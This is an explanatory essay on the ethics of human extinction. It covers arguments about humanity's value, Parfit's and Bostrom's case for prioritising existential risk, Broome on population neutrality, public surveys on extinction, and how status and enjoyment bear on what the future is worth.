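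Another possible reply is that humanity has no exact value. Fanciullo considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that two things can be "imprecisely equal". Neither Einstein nor Bach seems to have been the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, because then one more paper by Einstein would have made him greater. Similarly, survival with four good lives and survival with three might each be neither better nor worse than extinction, even though four good lives are better than three. A defender could then refuse to prefer extinction in these cases without giving humanity an exact value.

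Fanciullo accepts that this reply is coherent, and admits that he finds such cases hard to judge. But survival with ten slightly bad lives is still supposed to be worse than extinction. So at some point between four good lives and none, survival must change from being imprecisely equal to extinction to being worse. He can find only one principled place for the change, which is where the last good life disappears. He rejects this because making one life slightly better shouldn't change our judgement of the whole future so much. Putting the change there may not seem unreasonable in a population of ten, where one good life is a tenth of the total, but it is much less plausible if there is one barely good life among ten trillion.

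### Does every view with several values have this problem?

Fanciullo doesn't claim to have proved that humanity has no value of its own. He accepts that there may be a fact about how much it is worth that we cannot discover. But he thinks this should make us suspicious of the idea that it has such value, especially since counting only well-being gives a straightforward answer in every case.

The answers are straightforward because his example tells us how good each life is. In practice, a hedonist has to decide how much pleasure makes up for an hour of grief, and an objective list theorist has to weigh knowledge and friendship against pain. We could apply the same argument to the single life of a scientist who understands the universe deeply but is in mild pain every hour, replacing the painful hours one at a time with mildly pleasant ones. If knowledge has value of its own, her life should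 become worth living before the pleasant hours equal the painful ones, but it would be hard to justify any exact point. That difficulty seems a poor reason to conclude that knowledge adds nothing to a life.

Conservatives about value have the same difficulty. On Bader's reading of Cohen, we should replace a thing only if the gain is larger than the extra value it has because it exists, so we need to know how large that extra value is. Cohen left this question unanswered. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him telling readers not to expect him to say how much weight his conservative truth should have relative to other truths.

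Fanciullo could reply that Frick has to make all the comparisons that everyone else makes, plus one more. That is a reason to prefer the simpler view if the two are otherwise equally plausible. But Fanciullo grants that the idea of an additional value is more plausible at first, and the lack of an exact number doesn't seem enough to overturn that. Rough limits are often all we need. Someone who is sure that humanity's survival is worth a few slightly bad lives but not universal misery could support most work on preventing pandemics without knowing exactly where between these cases their judgement would change.

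Other philosophers have written little about the argument so far. As of March 2026, the citation database Scopus listed three works citing Fanciullo's paper.

### What the view recommends

Suppose Ines and Tom have a friend, Ruth, who agrees with Frick and gives high priority to anything that keeps humanity in existence. Like Tom, she would pay for refuges, but she would also care what was in them. If humanity includes its culture, a refuge needs books, musical instruments and people who can teach, as well as enough people to rebuild the population.

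Ruth would want to help civilisation recover after a collapse, but a simple bias towards existing things doesn't explain why. Nebel illustrates this with All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving. If All Souls became a Christian record label, Cohen's principle would give us a reason to preserve the label but none to bring back the college. It would similarly favour keeping whatever way of life the survivors of a collapse had adopted. Ruth can better explain her support for recovery by saying that recovery is good for humanity, or that humanity is more worth preserving when its people flourish.

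Ruth has little reason to want a larger population, except to make survival more secure. Suppose humanity could have ten billion people in each century for a thousand centuries, or a hundred billion in each century for nine hundred. If the lives are equally good, Tom chooses the larger population because nine times as many people get to live, while Ruth chooses the smaller one because humanity lasts longer.

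Her priorities may also require sacrifices from people now alive. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change. If it could cause extinction, preventing it might require people to give up so much that they suffer. She isn't sure whether humanity's value could outweigh that suffering.

Ruth faces a similar choice about the anti-ageing technology. Launching now, at a 10% risk, would give 7.2 billion people much longer lives in expectation, and nearly all of them would die during an eighty-year wait. But waiting would raise humanity's chance of surviving by five percentage points. Counting only the longer lives of present people and the value of humanity itself, Ruth should wait if humanity's survival is worth more to her than extending about 144 billion lives (7.2 billion divided by 0.05). To decide, she only needs to know whether it is worth more than that.

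## The value of future lives

Tom's calculation is simpler than Ruth's because he doesn't need a separate value for humanity. He only adds up the lives later people would have. But the calculation assumes it is a loss when someone who would have had a good life never exists.

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks readers to compare three outcomes:

- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
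- a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit expected most people to think that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. He thought the second difference was "very much greater", because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were scaled down to a day, the part so far would take up a fraction of a second.

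Counting deaths alone gives the opposite answer to Parfit's. With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99% kills 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors adds 80 million. Parfit is right only if the loss includes what would have happened later, even though nobody would be left to miss it. If ten trillion people would have lived later, as Tom supposes, the number of lives lost by killing the last 1% is more than 1,200 times the number lost by killing the first 99%. Tom could count each future life as a thousandth of a present one and still agree with Parfit.

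Parfit thought two very different groups would accept his claim. Classical utilitarians would accept it because extinction prevents an enormous amount of happiness. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would accept it because the greatest achievements in these areas are still to come. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Someone in the second group needn't care how many people live later, as long as some of them do great things.

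The claim also depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. Suppose peace would guarantee the long future, and the surviving 1% would have a 90% chance of recovering it. A war that kills 99% then removes a tenth of the expected future, and killing the survivors removes the other nine-tenths. If the chance of recovery were only 30%, most of the loss would have happened before the last 1% died. So even on Tom's way of counting, Parfit is right only if recovery is more likely than not.

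The later lives must also be good on the whole. Parfit was cautious about this. Mogensen quotes him writing in 2011 that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", and remarks that "might" falls far short of "will". The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people at all.

### Lives lost every second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applies Tom's way of counting to the whole region of space that people might settle. Stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy, which an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. He estimates what each second of delay costs, using the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours:

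1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, it would hold 10²³ people at a time.
2. If each person lives for about a century, a century of delay costs 10²³ lives.
3. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay costs about 3 × 10¹³ lives.

Bostrom puts the loss at over ten trillion lives per second of delay, which is at least as many lives as Tom expects in the entire future.

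His main estimate is far higher because it includes minds that run on computers. He supposes that a planet-sized computer around a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and each second of delay would prevent about 10²⁹ lives. He also mentions a calculation that gives 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but considers it too high for a lower bound because no known technology could use all the energy it assumes.

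These are estimates of how many people the resources could support. People may never settle other stars, but Parfit's argument doesn't depend on their doing so. Ten billion people per century for a billion years would come to 10¹⁷ lives on Earth alone, ten thousand times Tom's figure.

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because people usually think that most present lives are. He allows that these lives might be valuable for their relationships, character, self-expression or appreciation of beauty, and not only for their happiness. His conclusion requires that a good life doesn't count for less because many other people also have good lives, or because it comes later. He thinks both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. For example, variety might matter, and a larger population might add less and less of it. The loss from an existential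 catastrophe would still be enormous if another important part of what makes the future good kept growing with the number of lives.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argues that utilitarians should prioritize developing technology safely over developing it quickly, even if every second of delay means ten trillion fewer lives. His reason is that a delay loses only part of the future, while an existential catastrophe could destroy all of it. He says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

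He doesn't give the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years then loses 1% of that future's value, which equals the expected gain from raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. If humanity has only an 80% chance of getting that future, the expected loss from the delay is 80% as large, so it would take a delay of 12.5 million years to offset the extra percentage point.

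By this reasoning, Tom's choice about the anti-ageing technology is easy. He should wait, because the five percentage points he gains are worth about fifty million years of delay and the research takes only eighty years.

The result depends heavily on what happens after the present danger is over. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction in every later century, it could expect only about ten thousand more years, and one percentage point of safety now would be worth about a hundred years of delay. Tom would still wait eighty years for five points, but not for half a point. Toby Ord has a reason to expect a longer future. As Mogensen explains, Ord thinks humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before acquiring the wisdom and institutions to control that power. He considers this level of risk unsustainable, so he thinks the dangerous period will probably end within a few centuries,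 in safety or disaster. If he is right, getting through it could be worth far more than a hundred years of delay.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians. This is close to his "Maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. His conclusion about safety has been so influential that the title of his paper, "Astronomical waste", has changed its meaning. Bostrom meant the loss from settling space late, but according to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually mean the loss from never settling it, or from settling it badly.

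### What changes for people alive now

Bostrom's version of the person-affecting view recognises duties to people who will exist as well as those who already do, but in practice the duties to future people add very little. Any policy with large effects on the future changes who meets whom and when they conceive their children, so different people are born. Those people can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because they wouldn't have existed without it.

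Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. Suppose a country chooses a cheap but dangerous form of nuclear energy, and an accident kills thousands of people centuries later. If their lives were still worth living, the choice was worse for none of them. Parfit was sure something was wrong with the choice, and concluded that we need a principle about how many people live and how well they live, rather than one about harm to particular people. Ines can explain what is wrong with the choice only by appealing to what people now alive want for later generations.

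Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit much from the settlement of space. Sudden extinction would then deprive each of the world's six billion people (the population in 2003) of about forty years of life. He considers this comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but wouldn't automatically come first. Where Ines should put her effort would depend on where she could do the most good.

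Bostrom then supposes that some people now alive may live to benefit from it. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. Even a 1% chance could be extremely valuable, though this depends on how much people can gain from vast resources. Bill Gates, for example, isn't enormously happier than people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental abilities, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why further gains in these should stop being valuable.

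If so, Tom should still choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict, but Ines has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. Bostrom quantified this trade-off in his 2026 model.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Many people would reject Tom's calculation from the start. They think it is good to improve or lengthen the lives of people who exist, but neither good nor bad to add more people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality. He shares the intuition but argues that we have to give it up.

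Overcrowding doesn't explain the intuition, because existing people use resources too, and hardly anyone thinks we should be glad when they die. The intuition also affects many ordinary policies. When safer roads save young people, many of them go on to have children and grandchildren. The total well-being of these descendants is usually much greater than that of the people saved, but economists routinely leave it out when they calculate the benefits of road safety.

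Almost everyone thinks it is bad to create a person who will suffer terribly, and some think it is good to create one whose life will be superb. Broome calls the range between these extremes the neutral range. He first shows that "neutral" can't mean "exactly as good as not adding the person". Suppose a couple could have a daughter whose life would be worth 50 with a certain treatment as a baby and 30 without it, and both numbers are in the neutral range. If each life were exactly as good as no daughter, the two lives would be equally good. But the life with the treatment is better, because the treatment benefits her and harms nobody.

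A defender can say instead that having the daughter is neither better nor worse than not having her, and not exactly equal either. Other choices seem to be like this. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces, and it is plausible that neither option was better and that they weren't precisely equal. Broome's main objection is to this version of the intuition. The following case uses the man from his example and adds numbers for the woman:

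| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | lives 80 years | never exists |
| B | lives 80 years | lives 40 years |
| C | lives 60 years | lives 70 years |

Suppose that every year of life is equally good, and that lives of 40 and 70 years are both in the neutral range.

1. B is the same as A except that the woman exists, so B is not worse than A.
2. C is better than B, because the woman gains 30 years, the man loses only 20, and their lives are more equal.
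3. So C is not worse than A. If it were, B would be even worse, which contradicts step 1.

But in C the man lives twenty years less than in A, and a woman exists whose life is supposed to be neutral. A bad thing and a neutral thing together should be bad, yet C is not worse than A. The woman's existence has cancelled the man's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up other good and bad things.

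This matters for decisions because large policies nearly always change the size of the population. Broome's example is climate change, which will kill huge numbers of people and also affect how many are born for centuries. If the change in population is neutral in the greedy way, it could cancel out the badness of the deaths, and we could no longer say that climate change is bad, which Broome thinks is absurd.

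In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome adds that many people who find neutrality about population attractive also think extinction would be terrible. These beliefs conflict, because extinction is an extreme fall in population, and someone who is neutral about population shouldn't mind it for that reason.

Greediness is an even bigger problem for Ines. She wanted to ignore the ten trillion future people and oppose extinction because it would kill eight billion present ones. But if the absence of those future people is neutral in the greedy way, such a large difference in population could easily cancel the badness of eight billion deaths. Ines then couldn't say that extinction is worse than survival.

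### Ways to keep the intuition

Ines could reply that her claim is about our duties rather than about which outcomes are better. She might mean that we have duties to existing people but no duty to create new ones. Broome is more sympathetic to this version. A couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless, even if the world would be better with their child in it. He suggests that we might similarly have no responsibility for the size of the world's population. Ines could then keep her reason to prevent eight billion deaths and deny that she has to do anything for the sake of the ten trillion.

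In *Broome and the intuition of neutrality* (2009), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defends even the version about outcomes, arguing that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. He thinks there is no definite ranking because different preferences are permissible. One person may reasonably prefer a world with the extra woman in it, and another a world without her. This makes the cancelled harm less mysterious, since someone who is glad that the woman exists could reasonably think that her seventy years make up for the man's lost twenty. But Ines would then have to accept Tom's preferences as reasonable too. If somebody preferred an extinct world to one with ten trillion more people, she might have to call that reasonable as well.

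Ruth can be neutral about extra people and still horrified by extinction, because she wants humanity to last, not to grow. Frick discusses Broome's objection in the article where he defends humanity's final value. But Ruth still needs an answer to the objection, because the man in the example loses twenty years whether or not humanity is valuable.

A simpler way to stop distant generations from dominating every decision would be to give later well-being less weight. Broome rejects this because the same rule would apply to the past. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Caesar's Gallic Wars would count for more than 400 million deaths in the Second World War. We could avoid that by discounting only from the present onwards, but then the ranking of outcomes would change as time passed. A person could do what she should today, knowing that she should later try to undo it by the same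 standard.

Broome therefore concludes that there is at most one neutral level of well-being. Adding a person above that level makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. This doesn't prove that Tom is right. If the neutral level is 50, ten trillion future lives averaging 60 would be an enormous gain, but the same number averaging 40 would be an enormous loss, even if the people living them were glad to be alive. Broome says philosophers don't yet know enough about the value of population even to be sure whether increasing it is good or bad.

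Beckstead (2013) argues more confidently that person-affecting views face extreme difficulties, as do views on which each additional life adds less value than the one before. He argues that neither can plausibly defeat the case for giving priority to the far future. Broome's example supports the objection to person-affecting views, at least those that rank outcomes. But someone who gives up neutrality still has to say where the neutral level is.

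### A cost of the total view

Tom takes the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of well-being. This puts the neutral level at zero, the point at which a life is only just worth living. Ten billion people with lives worth 100 each have a total well-being of one trillion, while two trillion people with lives worth 1 each have a total of two trillion. On the total view, the second population is therefore better, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

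Tom could avoid it by raising the neutral level to 20. Each of the two trillion barely good lives would then make the world worse. But a life worth 10 would also make the world worse, even if the person living it was happy to exist and harmed no one.

Parfit considered other solutions, but none satisfied him. He thought that judging populations by their average well-being has absurd implications. He also considered limiting how much value a large number of people can add in any period. But he didn't think the badness of suffering could be limited in the same way, and he argued that limiting only the value people add leads to a different absurd conclusion. He admitted that he hadn't found a better theory, which he called Theory X, but he hoped that someone would.

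This is a serious objection to the total view, but a weaker one to Parfit's claim about nuclear war. Someone can deny that two trillion barely good lives are better than ten billion excellent ones and still think that a billion years of excellent lives would be much better than nothing. The objection matters more once extinction is unlikely and people must decide what kind of future to aim for. On the total view, Tom might have to give up much of the flourishing per person to make room for more people.

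### What people say about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

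The researchers tested several versions. One replaced the human victims with zebras. Another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover unless everyone died. The last version described a very long future with no war, crime or depression, in which people were much happier than they are today. The table gives the percentage who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater, as Parfit did:

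| | British public | American public | Oxford students | Supporters of reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the students who saw the plain comparison.

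Parfit was right about most people, but many changed their answers when the scenario was described differently. Schubert and colleagues think that people usually focus on the victims and forget about the long-term future. The reminder supports this explanation, since it roughly doubled the number who agreed with Parfit in both public samples. The sterility version, in which nobody dies, supports it less well. The increase among Americans was too small to be statistically reliable, and even in Britain fewer than half agreed with Parfit.

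The zebra result may have more to do with conservation than with future lives. People often care about saving an animal species without thinking of the happy animals that might be born if it survives. If participants thought about zebras in this way, their answers were closer to Ruth's view than to Tom's.

The version with a very good future had the largest effect, which suggests that people think extinction is worse when later lives would go well. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans in the same paper, participants who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, they expected the future to be about as good as the present. When asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly on Tom's side of neutral.

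The experiment doesn't show how much of the change was due to flourishing, though. Participants were also told that humanity would recover and last for a very long time, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. A participant who cared only about science and art would have had good reason to change their answer. It would help to test an equally long and secure future in which people were no happier than they are now, or were miserable.

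### Later surveys

Schubert and colleagues repeated the comparison in several of their own samples, but nobody seems to have replicated it independently by 2026. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked related questions in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In each of three surveys, 66% to 70% of participants said extinction within the next century would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good.

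The American participants also rated possible reasons for thinking extinction bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first resembles Parfit's concern for great achievements, and Ines would share the third. The second doesn't clearly support Tom's view, because a duty to protect future generations could mean protecting whoever is born or making sure that people are born.

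How highly people prioritise preventing extinction depends on how they are asked. In one American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. When participants in another survey ranked preventing extinction against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought there was a 5% chance of extinction this century but said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing it to be the top priority. The median Chinese answers were 15% and 40%.

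Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, some participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare and education than other participants did. In the other, participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by how good or bad it would be. This didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

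A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Ines would also consider preventing them a very high priority if she could, so ignoring future lives may not be why people rank extinction low. Coleman and colleagues suggest that some people may doubt that anyone can find measures that would make much difference. Most participants said that society could reduce the risk, but the researchers didn't ask by how much.

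## Status and enjoyment as things worth preserving

The reasons that people endorse most strongly in surveys about extinction leave out much of what they want from day to day. People spend much of their lives pursuing enjoyment and status (their standing compared with others). If survival matters as a means to whatever people want, it matters partly as a means to enjoyment and status.

### Ten people in a ranking

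Status is the main example of a positional good, one whose worth to its owner depends on having more of it than others. Suppose ten people live in a village and care only about how their wealth ranks. Their ranks run from 1 to 10 and add up to 55. If everyone becomes ten times richer, nobody's rank changes. If the poorest person overtakes the next poorest, one gains a place and the other loses one, so the total is still 55. Growth can therefore change who has status in the village, but not how much status there is in total.

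It is less obvious how much status would disappear if the whole village died. Suppose we give each villager a point for every person below them and subtract one for every person above them. The richest has 9 points, the next has 7, and so on down to −9 for the poorest, so the total is zero, the same as for an empty village. Counted this way, the status the richer five would lose by dying equals the negative status the poorer five would escape. A villager might object that last place is better than no place, just as a weak singer may be glad to be in the choir. That seems true, but the singer is glad to belong and to sing, which are not positional goods.

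A person near the top of a status ranking has a strong selfish reason to want the ranking to continue, but status alone gives much less reason to someone who counts everybody equally.

Growth may also make people care more about status. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1977 that as people get richer, more of what they want is positional, so they spend more time and money competing for it. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests that this could continue even in a utopia. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes such a future, in which superintelligence has made human labour obsolete and can supply almost anything. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about the book, points out that even people who could turn a mountain into candy couldn't all come first in a contest.

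### What people give up to be ahead

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, tried to measure how much people care about relative position. They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices:

- you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000;
- you earn $100,000 a year and others earn $200,000.

About half of the people surveyed preferred earning $50,000 and being ahead of others to earning $100,000 and not being ahead. The survey also asked about other goods, and according to the economist Robin Hanson's summary in *Mea Culpa*, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional and vacation time was the least. In a 2005 survey by the same researchers, health and safety were among the least positional. People apparently don't want safety mainly to be safer than others, which makes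 safety from catastrophe easier to agree on than income.

The results for income vary. In one version of the survey, 33% chose the lower income with the amounts above, and 48% did when every amount was four times as large. This is what we would expect if Hirsch's argument were right, though the incomes were imaginary, so nobody gave up real money.

Most surveys of this kind have used small groups or people who were easy to recruit. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Participants could choose a world where they received €3,000 a month and others received €2,000, choose one where they received €4,000 and others received €6,000, or say they had no preference. About 33% chose to be ahead, while more than half chose the larger income. Fewer chose the relative advantage in leisure (25%) or in having less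 debt (16%). Their own child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. Participants who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage in income, which suggests that the question measures concern for status.

These surveys don't separate being better off than others from appearing better off. To separate the two, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, ran an experiment with 4,934 Americans that varied what participants earned, what others earned and what others believed the participants earned. Because people may not like to admit to vanity, the researchers asked some participants to predict the most popular choice and paid them for being right. These predictions suggest that a person earning $50,000 a year would give up about $82 to lower everyone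 else's average income by 1%, and about $130 to make others think she earned 1% more. The researchers estimate that privately knowing one is richer matters at most a fifth as much as appearing richer.

When participants answered for themselves, they preferred on average to seem poorer. Bottan and colleagues think participants were hiding their real preferences. They may be right, but participants might also have overestimated other people's vanity, in which case their predictions about others exaggerate the concern for status. Even in the predictions, preferences differed. Some people would pay to raise the incomes of others, perhaps because a richer society has better public services. When the question was about school grades instead of income, participants wanted others to think highly of their own grades but preferred their peers to do well too.

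### Enjoyment, and how far it can grow

Enjoyment seems better worth preserving than status. If ten people enjoy a concert, no one's pleasure has to reduce anyone else's, and all ten could enjoy a better concert more. If everyone in a village died, no enjoyment would be left there, so their deaths would be a loss however we count, provided they had more pleasure than pain.

But enjoyment may level off as wealth grows. A first warm coat makes a great difference in winter, while a tenth makes almost none. Beyond some level of wealth, the main ways to get more enjoyment might be to live longer, have more people enjoying themselves, or change what people can feel. Ines would be interested in the longer lives, which is why the anti-ageing technology tempts her. Tom would be just as interested in the extra people.

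Enjoyment may also depend on status more than the concert suggests. In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown used data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Income and rank rise together within a country, but comparing countries makes them easier to separate, because the same income can rank near the top in a poor country and near the bottom in a rich one. They found that moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income ranking was associated with a rise of about one point in people's ratings of their lives on a ten-point scale. Once they took rank into account, the amount of income made no statistically significant difference. The same was true of a measure that combined enjoyment and laughter.

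This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that growth is useless. The analysis adjusted for differences between countries, such as their level of development. Without that adjustment, the amount of income did matter, probably because richer countries have better services and infrastructure. Growth could therefore make everyone's life more enjoyable by paying for hospitals, even if a private pay rise pleases people mostly by moving them past their neighbours. The link with rank also disappeared when the researchers adjusted incomes for household size, which is a reason for some caution, although they suggest this is because people compare the incomes they can see.

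### What a selfish person does with a vast fortune

If people in the future want mainly status and enjoyment, Tom might worry that they will use their enormous resources for little else. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an argument that even rather selfish people would turn to moral aims once they were rich enough. It supposes that spending on oneself brings less and less satisfaction, while spending on moral aims keeps bringing the same amount. Economists call preferences of this form quasilinear. For example, let a person's satisfaction be

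100·ln(x) + 0.001·y,

where x is what she spends on herself, y is what she spends on moral aims, and ln is the natural logarithm. Another dollar spent on herself adds about 100/x, and another dollar spent on moral aims always adds 0.001. When she is spending $1,000 on herself, the next dollar there adds 0.1, a hundred times as much as a dollar for moral aims. At $100,000 the two are equal, and beyond that she does better to spend every further dollar on moral aims:

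| Wealth | Spent on herself | Spent on moral aims | Moral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $900,000 | 90% |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | $999.9 million | 99.99% |

If her moral concern were a hundred times weaker, she would keep $10 million for herself and still give 99% of the billion to moral aims. So if the argument is right, Tom only needs future people to survive, become extremely rich and care a little about moral aims.

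The argument fails for people with a selfish desire that never levels off. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the examples of someone who finds 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, and someone who wants to own galaxies as other people collect stamps. Suppose our rich person also gets 0.01 from every dollar she spends on her collection. She would then spend $10,000 on ordinary comforts and the rest on the collection, because a dollar spent there always adds ten times as much as a dollar spent on moral aims. However rich she becomes, she gives nothing to moral aims, even though she cares about them as much as before.

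If someone seeks status by being the richest, her demand for wealth levels off once she is ahead. But if many people want to be the richest, they can't all be satisfied, and *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that their combined demand for wealth has no limit. If two rivals each want the larger monument, either will stop building once hers is larger, but the other will then start again. They could use up two galaxies this way, although neither wanted a monument of any particular size.

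People may also be wrong about what is good. Someone with a galaxy to spare might fill it with temples to her god. If that god doesn't exist, or has no use for temples, this achieves very little. The argument establishes only that a rich person will put most of her money into whichever of her wants has the most slowly diminishing returns, not which want that will be.

The richest people alive today don't behave like the woman in the table either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and could earn $800 billion a year from it, but give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The comparison is rough, since some plan to give their fortunes away later. Still, a billionaire who spent $100,000 a year on herself and gave away the rest would be very unusual.

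### Paying together for what nobody would buy alone

Even quite selfish people can do better if they agree to contribute on condition that others do too. The economist Milton Friedman observed that he was distressed by the sight of poverty and benefited from its relief, but benefited equally whoever paid, so he might contribute only if everyone else did. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls something a moral public good if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they gain from it personally. One of its examples is lowering existential risk, though that is also an ordinary public good because people want to survive.

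To see how much difference it makes to pay together, suppose that ten billion people have $10,000 each. Each of them gets diminishing satisfaction from ordinary comforts and constant satisfaction from making computer simulations of themselves. They all also place some value on a shared good, such as new civilisations of flourishing people, but a dollar's worth of it pleases each of them only a five-billionth as much as a dollar's worth of their own simulations. Forethought works out what they would buy:

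| | Comforts | Simulations of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Each person decides alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone agrees to pay together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If everyone agrees to give up a dollar for the shared good, each person gets ten billion dollars' worth of it, which is twice as good for her as a dollar's worth of simulations. This holds even if people stay just as selfish and their selfish wants never level off, so it applies even to the galaxy collector.

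But each person would like it even better if everyone else paid while she kept making simulations. Governments deal with this free-riding by taxing people. Forethought tentatively favours a future in which many people share power and can vote to tax themselves for goods they all value. It finds voluntary agreements surprisingly hard to design. With advanced enough technology, someone might even alter her own mind so that she no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to pay for it.

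The result also depends on how people respond to a bargain. Donors today rarely give a larger share of their income when they learn that a charity achieves more than they had thought. If people always give 5% whatever it buys, an agreement that makes each dollar achieve more won't lead them to give more dollars. Some people would also get more from an agreement with a smaller group. A nationalist might value help for her nation a hundred times as much as help for the world. She would rather pool her money with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people, because the larger group is only ten times the size. People might also agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly. So the proposal does little to answer the worry about mistaken moral aims, and could make the problem worse by directing more money to them.

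If the two rivals building monuments agreed to build a tenth as much, the larger monument would still be larger, and each rival would have most of her galaxy left for other things. According to The Economist, Bostrom makes this point about some kinds of competition, which he considers failures of coordination. Cosmetic surgery may be a present-day example. Harvard Magazine reports Solnick's explanation that if people want to be better-looking than others, everyone who has surgery raises the standard for everyone else. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that such competition often imposes real economic costs on others, not just envy, and proposes a remedy modelled on the charges governments use to curb pollution.

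Competition to be first could do far more harm when it involves a dangerous technology. Suppose the heads of two companies each want to be remembered as the person who ended ageing. If both spent another ten years on safety, whoever was ahead could stay ahead and everyone would face a lower risk. But if only one waits, she loses her place. Both may therefore launch early, even though each would prefer that both wait. Their desire for status then makes catastrophe more likely, even though no one can admire them unless humanity survives.

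### What can be said for status

The village had only one ranking, but real people have many. If each of ten villagers is the best at something different and cares most about that, all ten can be first in the ranking that matters to them. The ranks in each activity still add up to 55, but ranking near the bottom no longer hurts anyone much.

Group size also matters. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar used the brains and group sizes of other primates to estimate that a natural human group has about 150 members. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Dunbar's Function* (2008) argues that living among billions harms people emotionally, though it doesn't take Dunbar's figure literally. People constantly hear about the richest and most beautiful strangers alive, and have little chance of being the best at anything important. If eight billion people lived in separate groups of 150, there would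 be about 53 million best storytellers instead of one. Yudkowsky also imagines minds that could keep track of many more relationships, so that everyone might eventually belong to a single real community.

More rankings help only if other people take them seriously. If Bottan and colleagues are right that appearing to be ahead matters much more than knowing that one is, someone can't satisfy a desire for status by inventing a sport and becoming its champion. They also need an audience that cares about the sport, and people's attention is limited.

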